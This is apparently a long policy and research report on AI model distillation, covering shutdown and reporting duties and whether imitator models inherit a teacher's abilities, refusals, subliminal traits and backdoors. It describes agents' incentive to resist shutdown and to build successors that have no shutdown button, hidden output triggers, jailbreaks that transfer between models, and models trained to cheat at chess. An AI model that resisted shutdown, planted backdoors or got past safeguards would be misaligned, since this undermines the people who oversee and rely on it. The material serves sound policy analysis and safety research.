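| California's SB 53, in force | Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, that results in death or injury | No |

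New York and SB 1047 also listed critical failures of technical or administrative controls, which might have covered a campaign that extracted protected reasoning on a large scale. Both set a 72-hour deadline.

A clear reporting duty could give the AI Office the early warning about small student models that the EU's compute threshold does not provide. The teacher's developer may notice a distillation campaign while the student is still in training, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. Its report could name the suspected maker and the abilities it was trying to copy, so that the office would know which model to test on release. A mistaken report would do limited damage, since the office would still have to test the student before acting.

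Providers do not have to wait for the law to settle the definition, because the AI Office expects proactive reporting from them in addition to incident reports. The European Commission promises to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. It could also revise its guidelines to name large-scale extraction of outputs, but it would have to set a minimum size, since the campaigns in Anthropic's September report ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges.

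### Where shutdown duties exist now

Existing shutdown duties concern a company's own products. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a general-purpose model's provider to withdraw or recall that model. Article 20 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, but only if they placed it on the market or put it into service themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mainly require disclosure, and neither requires a developer to build a way to shut down its model.

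Voluntary commitments have the same limit. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, which Anthropic has since accused of distilling Claude. Each company's promise covers only the models it makes, so any imitator of Claude that Zhipu made would fall under Zhipu's promise, not Anthropic's.

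Developers' own safety frameworks are similar. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to taking a model out of service, or in some cases deleting its weights, if it could not contain the risks. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but even the 2024 version included no commitments about models trained by others.

No known 2026 bill would require a developer to shut down another company's model. Developers have asked for measures against companies that distil their models. According to 新智元, OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls.

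### Why SB 1047 stopped at the developer's control

California came closest to a general shutdown duty with the vetoed SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Covered models were, broadly, those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use this ability and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

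A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of covered models and "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled. This definition did not cover an imitator.

A student model trained on a covered model's answers was not a derivative under the bill. Every kind of derivative in the bill was a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, fine-tuned, combined with other software or changed after training in some other way, and the student's maker never had the original to copy. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it may have left out even some real copies.

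An imitator was also outside the developer's control, and the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. If a company had published a covered model's weights, it would have had to shut down the copies on its own servers but not those on other people's. It would be odd for a law to require more for a model that merely resembles the original.

Two provisions of SB 1047 concerned models other than the developer's own. One required the developer's safety protocol to explain how testing addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create "another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm. That could include output distillation, but only if the resulting model was itself a covered model, and the 70-billion-parameter student in the earlier example was far too small to qualify.

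The other provision concerned companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The California Legislature did not limit this duty to models of a particular origin, so the provision could have stopped a very large imitator. The duty fell on the cluster operator, not on the developer whose model had supplied the training data. An operator would have had no such duty for a customer using only enough computing power to train the example student, and the insurer in Lyon runs its model on its own servers.

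### The argument from corrigibility

A more theoretical case for extending shutdown duties to imitators comes from research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether one could design an agent without that reason.

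In their model, the agent has a shutdown button and two sets of preferences, written as utility functions. It follows U_N until someone presses the button, and then U_S, which favours shutting down safely. The combined preferences must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent must also create only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands.

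The condition on successors closes an obvious loophole. If the agent delegates its work to a second program that has no button, pressing the first agent's button stops only that agent, and the work continues. One design that Soares and colleagues examined adjusts the agent's utility so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes its motive to interfere with the button but gives it no motive to build one into its helpers. None of the designs they studied met all the conditions.

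Supporters of extending shutdown to imitators can point to the same loophole. In the Lyon example, the American developer closes its API, but a model with similar abilities keeps answering. If a shutdown is meant to end a dangerous behaviour, this one has failed in much the same way as when an agent leaves a helper running.

But Soares and colleagues were writing about what an agent builds, and engineers at another company built the imitator. They collected the teacher's answers, chose the imitator's design and ran the training. A teacher could therefore meet the condition fully and still have imitators that nobody can switch off.

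The distinction is less clear if the teacher does more of the work of training the student. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers, and a capable coding agent could write the training program, select the data and monitor the run. The agent would then be helping to build a successor, though on a customer's instructions. A developer that took the 2015 condition seriously might train its model to refuse such work when the model recognised it. That would help prevent imitation but would not give the developer any control over a finished student.

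Another question is whose commands the successor should obey. The 2015 model has a single group of programmers in charge. An imitator may be corrigible to its own maker, stopping at once when told to, while the teacher's developer has no way to stop it. Corrigibility research explains why a shutdown mechanism should survive when an agent makes new agents, but not why one company should control the shutdown of another company's model.

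### Whether a close imitator is the same agent

Denying that the imitator is a separate agent could rescue the argument. People don't generally think that moving a model's weights to another data centre creates a new agent, so an agent's identity cannot depend on its hardware. Quantising changes every weight slightly, yet most people would still call the result the same model. It may therefore seem natural to identify an agent with its algorithm, the procedure that turns its inputs into outputs. On this view, if an imitator has learned much of the original model's procedure, the original is in a sense still partly running after its developer shuts it down.

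Decision theory uses a related idea. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places. For instance, an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. The paper is about how agents should decide, not about regulation, but the idea shows that an agent need not be tied to one physical system.

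The main reply is that two systems with similar outputs may run different algorithms. Two programs can sort any list of names into the same order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted parts. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could give the same answers as an intelligent person without doing any of the same thinking.

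Distillation leaves plenty of room for such differences. Many settings of the weights can produce a low training loss, and the student can differ from its teacher in size and design. The student's developer compares the two models only on the prompts it collected, so a student trained on programming answers might match the teacher on programming but respond differently to an order to stop working.

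A defender could compare functions, meaning the overall relation between inputs and outputs, instead of algorithms. The two sorting programs would then count as the same, and the student's inner workings would no longer matter. But a student would have to agree with its teacher on all inputs to be the same agent, and no real imitator does, so the defender would have to accept partial agreement as enough.

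Treating two models as partly the same agent because their answers partly agree makes the test far too broad. Suppose two companies independently train models that each answer 90 per cent of a test's questions correctly, and each question has one right answer. The models must agree on at least 80 per cent of the questions, because each gets only 10 per cent wrong. An order to shut down one developer's model would then extend to every competent competitor.

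The defender could count only the similarities that came from copying. This would exclude independently developed models, but it would also abandon the original argument, under which two systems running the same algorithm are the same agent regardless of how the second one came about. The test would become a lineage test, which requires proving where a model came from.

If the imitator were the teacher running elsewhere, the teacher's shutdown would be incomplete, but it would not follow that the teacher's developer had to complete it. A regulator could accept that the two are the same model and still order the imitator's developer, or whoever operates the machines, to shut the imitator down.

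### Control and the acts of other people

A frontier developer normally could not fulfil a duty to shut down an imitator, because it has no copy of the imitator's weights, no access to the servers and may not know who is using the model. Fining the developer for this failure would punish it for another company's conduct without making the imitator any safer.

A developer could conceivably prepare for this by hiding a trigger in its answers, hoping that any student model trained on them would stop working when it received a certain phrase. This would be dangerous, because anyone who discovered the phrase could disable the insurer's system, and models that researchers trained on the answers with permission would have the same flaw. The student's maker might also remove the trigger by filtering the data or training the model further.

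A duty to assist the regulator is more realistic. The law could require the developer to preserve its records of a campaign, hand them over and help test the suspected imitator. The regulator would then have information that only the developer holds, and the order to stop would still come from an authority that can direct it at the right company.

Supporters might instead hold the developer responsible for the damage an imitator does. New York's original RAISE Act had a rule, since repealed, on harm caused by other people. Under the New York State Senate's text, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different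 design, security measures or safety protocols.

When an imitator causes harm, at least two groups usually stand between the developer and that harm: those who trained the student and those who misused it. The teacher's contribution might be too small to count as a substantial factor if the student's maker could have acquired the dangerous ability from public research or another company's model. The teacher's share of the training data alone would not settle this, since 2 per cent of the data could supply nearly all of a student's skill at breaking into networks.

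Developers have made it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable by publishing detailed accounts of distillation and warning that the resulting models could help attackers. However, foreseeing that someone will train a student model is not the same as foreseeing a particular attack as a probable consequence.

The October results bear on whether the developer could have prevented the harm. A plaintiff could cite them as proof that effective security measures existed, especially against a developer that had not adopted them. Because the results show that extraction fell but did not stop, Anthropic could reply that it had done what was reasonable.

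The clause would have applied only in limited circumstances anyway. Critical harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that committed what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. An attack on a power grid by a person using an imitator's advice would fit neither category. Harm from a weapon or an autonomous crime could qualify even if the model directly involved was an imitator, because the definition mentioned no model for weapons and only "an artificial intelligence model" for autonomous crimes. But the developer's own use, storage or release of a frontier model still had to cause or materially enable the harm.

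If a case had met every condition, a court might have ordered the developer to improve its defences or stop offering the teacher model, under the Act's rules on safeguards and deployment. The clause gave the developer no power over the imitator and no duty to switch it off. The New York State Senate also expressly allowed a developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

### The incentive to restrict access

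The more a developer is held responsible for imitators, the more reason it has to limit who can use its models and what those users can see. It could demand proof of identity, refuse customers in some countries, cap the number of requests or hide the model's reasoning altogether. Some of these measures are sensible precautions, but honest customers bear part of the burden.

The present defences already cause some inconvenience to legitimate users. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that changing the context around a reasoning block has legitimate uses, which the company supports through other methods. The restriction on such changes applies to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to new accounts for some other models. 许超 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for Anthropic's classifier, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked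 requests per million legitimate ones, and customers have to pay for them.

Hiding reasoning can also make AI agents harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did in a complicated task. O'Shei concedes that reasoning is not always a reliable account, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and seeing it may let someone intervene before the agent does damage. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from imitators could therefore make the original model less safe to use. Developers could reduce this problem by giving full reasoning to customers they have checked, though small companies and independent researchers would probably find it harder to qualify.

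Competition is another concern. Developers have commercial reasons to stop rivals from learning from their models, whether or not those models are dangerous. A legal duty to prevent distillation would let them present almost any restriction as compliance. The regulator would have to judge whether a restriction protected the public or the developer's market share, and the developer would have most of the relevant information.

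Restricting the duty to dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, could limit these effects, but it may leave out much of the useful training material. In the OpenAI experiment that O'Shei describes, student models trained on ordinary coding and defensive security work learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, and 新智元 reports that the benefit appeared in cybersecurity tests. A rival could acquire an offensive skill from answers that each look harmless, so a developer that watched only for dangerous questions might miss the rival's campaign.

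Liability could also discourage openness. Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings voluntarily, and other developers can copy the defences they describe. If courts could use such reports to show that a later harm was foreseeable and preventable, company lawyers would advise publishing less. A law that requires reporting could bar courts from using a prompt, honest report as evidence of fault, while keeping a developer liable if it ignored a campaign to train on its model's outputs.

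## Whether an imitator carries over its teacher's dangers and safeguards

If a regulator shuts down a dangerous model and its imitators keep running, the remaining danger depends on what the imitators learned. They may have picked up the teacher's abilities, its tendency to refuse harmful requests, or a disposition that nobody has noticed in either model. Researchers have tested for all three, mostly in small models. The results depend heavily on which of the teacher's answers the imitator's developer collected and which weights the imitator started from.

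### Abilities

Early imitators copied their teacher's style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

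The students did much worse on standard tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest LLaMA model answered 20 per cent correctly before this training and 15 per cent after, while ChatGPT answered 31 per cent correctly. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. The students had mainly learned format and tone. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student with the most training data did the same 81 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training.

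A narrower dataset worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these alone raised the same LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27 per cent, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. A maker that wants one dangerous skill may therefore need far less data than one that wants to match all of the teacher's abilities. A regulator who finds such a skill in a teacher would want to know whether the imitator's maker collected answers on that subject.

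The ChatGPT of 2023 usually gave its conclusions with little working. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps, and student models learn much more from those. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 (2025) describes fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. This student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, while R1 solved 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and that model solved 47.0 per cent.

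DeepSeek had access to its own model's full reasoning, whereas a rival imitating a closed model would have to extract that model's reasoning. But in Anthropic's experiment, students trained only on summaries of Claude's reasoning were not far behind those trained on the full reasoning. Methods for learning from outputs alone are also improving. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which proposes one such method, acknowledges that better methods could speed up the transfer of undesirable behaviour into cheap students.

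### Tests of models that allegedly learned from American teachers

Government testers have found that some alleged imitators are far behind the leading American models in at least one dangerous skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The American models achieved the most severe kind of attack, which gives the attacker full control of the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it in none.

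The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap, and the teachers' safeguards are a plausible reason why. The testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. A distiller with access only to the public versions would collect few worked examples of attacks. If this explains the gap, an imitator may lack the skills its teacher's developer guards most closely, at least until someone bypasses the safeguards.

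Other possible explanations are that Moonshot collected answers only about ordinary programming, or that it relied on American models less than the security agencies allege. Nobody outside Moonshot can compare K3 with a version trained without those answers, so outsiders cannot tell from the test scores how much of K3's ability came from a teacher model.

The gap in general ability seems smaller. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. An imitator that far behind can still match a teacher released a year ago, so an order against an older model is more likely to leave equally capable imitators in use than an order against a new one.

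A student's score on a public test can also exaggerate its ability. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of expert science knowledge, and then trained a small Qwen student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student scored 31.3 per cent on GPQA, compared with 26.3 per cent for a student whose teacher did not have that fine-tuning.

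That difference is only about ten questions, and chance could explain part of it. The gap was wider, at 8 percentage points, on a larger science test for which the teacher had been trained on separate practice questions. If the Commission designates imitators by capability, it would be safer to include private tests, as CAISI does, because neither the student nor its teacher is likely to have been trained on the questions.

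### Refusals and other safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of American models. It published no refusal tests with this claim, but part of the claim follows from how safeguards work. A commercial developer usually trains its model to refuse some requests and runs separate filters on requests and answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so a model trained on the outputs cannot acquire them. Refusals appear in the outputs, but a developer collecting programming answers has little reason to keep them in its training data.

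Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested a student model trained only on its teacher's harmless answers. They sent 48,000 medical questions to the teacher, a medical model called Meditron-7B, and fine-tuned the student, Llama-3 8B, on 25,000 of the answers for about $12. They then gave 50 harmful requests, such as one for a forged prescription, to the student, the teacher and the original Llama model. An automated judge rated the student's answers unsafe for 43 of the requests, the teacher's for 33 and the original Llama's for 23.

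The student was therefore less safe than either of the models it came from. However, Meditron itself gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests, so it was a poor teacher of safety. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Meditron's answers from the effect of fine-tuning on any medical text. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety across several model families after distillation on harmless tasks. Those students already refused unsafe requests before the training, so a maker that starts from an open-weight model may weaken the safeguards that the model's original developer built in.

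Other experiments show that refusals can transfer. As Gudibande and colleagues added more ChatGPT conversations to the training data, their student models produced less toxic text and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. Their result probably differs from Jahan and Sun's because ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT include refusals.

A maker can also transfer refusals deliberately. *SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's students learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. A maker that wanted a safe imitator could presumably do something similar, though it would need a teacher set up for the purpose.

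Student models can also inherit caution unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information in 5.1 per cent of cases, against 22.4 per cent for the ordinary ones. But they refused to answer 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, against 0.5 per cent. A regulator who tested only one of these areas could misjudge how safe such a model was.

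Results for the alleged imitators vary too. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports on CAISI's tests of models with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. Three DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95 to 100 per cent of these tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models. A Just Security article arguing for measures against Chinese developers describes Chinese models' safeguards as consistently weak.

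But NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, reported in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. If DeepSeek and Zhipu both distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the difference between their models suggests that each developer's own safety training matters a great deal.

Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable for a developer that collects only useful answers and adds no safety training, but too strong as a general rule. Inherited refusals may offer little protection if the imitator's weights are public. NIST points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

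There is some reason to expect a jailbreak that works on a teacher to work on its imitator. A 2025 study by Angell and colleagues, cited by Mansurov and colleagues, found that jailbreaks transfer more easily between models with similar internal representations, and that distillation on harmless data makes transfer more likely. The regulator could quickly try the same prompts on the imitator. Even if those prompts failed, other jailbreaks could still work, since the imitator's refusals may come from different training.

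### Faults that show in the training data

Some faults pass to a student because the teacher's answers display them. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) covers small agents that are supposed to follow a policy but may break it after a run of correct decisions. The researchers compared a safe teacher with one that had this weakness, and reduced both teachers' conversations to sequences of actions so that the training sets differed only in what the teachers did. The safe teacher's students were fully safe in the tests, while the other teacher's students broke the policy in most of the episodes that invited the mistake.

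A regulator who finds a fault of this kind in a teacher has good reason to suspect it in any imitator trained on the teacher's answers to the same kind of task. The imitator's maker may not filter the fault out, because an action that breaks a policy can look competent. The regulator has much less reason to suspect the fault if the maker collected no answers on that kind of task.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

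A student model can also pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

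The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why shared starting weights should matter, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose that both models start from the weights θ₀ and that the teacher's extra training changes them by a small amount Δ_T. For any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J Δ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

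Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore never move against the direction in which the teacher's weights moved, and they usually move partly along it. This is true even if the inputs are numbers and the teacher's extra training was about owls. The argument guarantees nothing if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different and the teacher's weight change, Δ_T, is no longer a meaningful direction for it. The argument also assumes small steps and access to the teacher's exact outputs, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in practice.

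Later experiments found the same effect with more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) modified a Qwen model so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. They then trained copies of the original Qwen on 100,000 number sequences from the modified model. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original. The training used the modified model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which developers rarely get when they imitate another developer's model.

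### Transfer between different model families

A pure imitator starts from different weights than its teacher, so the results for unrelated models matter most. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. Nemotron, from another model family, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its 9.3 per cent after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Lack of capacity doesn't explain Nemotron's low score, because it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

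Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer. They used number sequences to try to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, another open model family. With OLMo as the teacher, the Qwen student named each animal less often than before. With Qwen as the teacher, the share of the OLMo student's answers naming dogs rose from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent, and the share naming tigers fell from 11.3 to 6.2 per cent.

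But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between unrelated models. They ran thousands of experiments on small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and in 14 per cent of runs between Pythia and OLMo, still far more often than chance would produce.

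The effect between families was small. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for pairs from the same Pythia model and 2.5 points for pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required training so long that it damaged the student's general use of language. The different results are compatible if transfer between families exists but is usually too weak to detect in a few runs.

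Ordinary text may carry more than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute over "phantom transfer", in which a teacher's answers to everyday instructions pass a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to a model from another family. The original researchers had removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the preference. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, and people and language models could often spot them. In phantom transfer between families, the student may therefore simply be learning from what its data contain.

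A hidden disposition in a teacher is only weak evidence that a pure imitator has it too. The evidence is stronger if both models started from the same weights, which can happen even if the student's developer never had access to the teacher's fine-tuned weights. For example, a company might fine-tune an open-weight Qwen model and sell access to it only through an API. If a rival then trains the original Qwen model on the API's answers, it recreates the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest.

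Whether a student picks up its teacher's traits also depends on the amount of data. In experiments with a shared base model, Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student trained through a rank-1 adapter, which allows only very restricted changes to the weights, named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time. A student trained with all of its weights adjustable did so 3 per cent of the time, and needed orders of magnitude more data to acquire the preference. The campaigns reported in 2026 were large enough that a shortage of data may not protect a student that shares its teacher's base.

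### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Mansurov and colleagues gave teacher models a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing certain words, and then trained student models from the same families on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions. Some students were trained only on the text, and others on the teacher's probabilities for each token. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best. The teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent.

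| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Most imitators get only the teacher's text, so a backdoor in the teacher would usually not reach them. If the imitator's maker never includes the trigger in its prompts, that text won't show the backdoor behaviour, although the teacher's output probabilities can still contain faint signs of the rule linking the trigger to the behaviour.

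Large amounts of text can make up for some of the missing information. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the text of 4.5 million number sequences from that teacher answered in French for up to 17.0 per cent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. It showed no sign of the rule before about 3.4 million examples. The student shared its teacher's base model, so the result is weak evidence about a pure imitator.

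### Abilities that the teacher has suppressed

A teacher model may have a dangerous ability that its developer has trained it not to use. Developers can also try to remove the ability, which researchers call unlearning, but a little more training often brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether the ability would return as easily in a student trained on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning.

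Researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean by three different methods. They used the suppressed model as a teacher, training a student with random starting weights to match its outputs, a process called distillation. They then trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The teacher recovered its Korean quickly and the student much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Tests with multiplication and division gave similar results, though distillation helped less when the teacher could still solve some of the problems it was meant to have forgotten.

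The starting weights made the difference. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean. The bilingual model learned to match them almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean much faster than a new model trained on the same outputs, because its weights retained the ability even though its answers didn't show it.

A pure imitator is therefore unlikely to inherit an ability that its teacher never shows. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model because a short course of fine-tuning restores its knowledge of biological weapons. An imitator that started from random weights and learned only from the model's ordinary answers would probably not have that weakness. The students in the experiment had more to learn from than this imitator would, because they were trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

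There are two exceptions. First, a teacher that refuses to answer may still contain the dangerous knowledge, and a developer that gets past the refusals can train a student on the answers. Second, a student built on open weights may already have that knowledge from its base model's training. The regulator would then find the same defect in both models, even though the student did not inherit it from the teacher.

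### Testing an imitator for a known defect

In the Lyon example, the insurer's model may well be able to help with attacks on power grids if many of the American model's answers it learned from dealt with network security, but it may not if they were about insurance or ordinary programming, unless its open-weight base already had the skill. The Commission may not know what the answers contained, but the weights of the insurer's model are public, so the Commission can run the test that revealed this skill in the American model on it too.

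The Commission would also need to know when the maker collected its data, because a student learns from the teacher as it was at that time. If the American developer introduced the fault in a later update, the student could not have learned it from the teacher. The student could still have the fault if the developer later fixed it for its own customers, because the fix would not change a copy that had already been trained.

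A student may also have faults that its teacher's ordinary users never see. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the stolen data are less useful. A student trained on those altered responses could be less reliable in ways that tests of the teacher would not reveal.

An imitator's developer can have a similar effect through what it asks the teacher to write. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from them. A model trained on this material would learn the behaviour DeepSeek requested, which may differ from how Claude normally responds.

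Backdoors are the hardest defects to test for because, without the trigger, even a long series of normal results would not rule one out in an imitator. If the teacher's developer has found the trigger, it can share it with the regulator, who can try it on every suspected imitator in an afternoon.

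## Whether it can be proved that one model was trained on another's outputs

A regulator can test an imitator for a dangerous skill without knowing which model it learned from. But enforcing a duty based on lineage, like the one in New York's repealed distillation clause, requires showing that the maker trained the imitator on a particular teacher's outputs. Different parties hold the evidence that could show this.

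| Evidence | Who can obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's access logs | The teacher's developer; resellers and cloud companies for their own traffic | They record who collected answers but not what happened to them afterwards |
| The imitator's training records | Its maker, or an authority that can compel the maker to produce them | They may be false, incomplete or abroad |
| Statistical marks in the outputs | Whoever holds the secret key and can query the imitator | The teacher's developer must add them before the maker collects its data |
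| Tests on the finished imitator | Anyone who can query it, though some tests need its weights or token probabilities | They can mistake ordinary similarity for copying |

### What the teacher's logs can show

Anthropic's accusations rest largely on its own records of who sent which requests. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that request metadata let Anthropic trace some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. That is good evidence of who collected the answers, but it doesn't by itself show that they were used for training, because a customer can use one model for several purposes. The NSA, CISA and FBI, for example, accuse MiniMax of distilling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but also say that MiniMax used it for ordinary software development.

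Intermediaries make the customer harder to identify. The agencies describe a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", and resellers whose systems automatically obscure who sent a request. According to TechInformed, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP cautions that finding a proxy does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

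Logs also contain the text of the answers. If an authority obtained the student's training data, it could search the data for those answers, and thousands of exact matches would be hard to explain any other way. Saved answers strengthen some statistical tests even when only the student's maker has seen the training data.

### How a watermark leaves a trace in a student

A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. In one common scheme, the program combines the key with the last few tokens, called the window, to choose a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list", then makes those tokens slightly more likely. The list changes with every new window, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

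In N tokens of unmarked text, about N/4 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(N × ¼ × ¾). Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 2,700 green ones. The expected number is 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 43, so the excess is 4.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large in about two of every million samples, a probability called the p-value.

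A student learns to predict the teacher's tokens, so it also learns some of the teacher's preference for green ones, at least after windows that appeared in its training data. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues were the first to show that a tester can reliably detect this learned preference in a language model, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the first-generation Llama model of the same size on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The table gives the share of watermarked text that was enough for detection, with the p-value.

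| What the tester has | With the student's weights | Through an API only |
|---|---|---|
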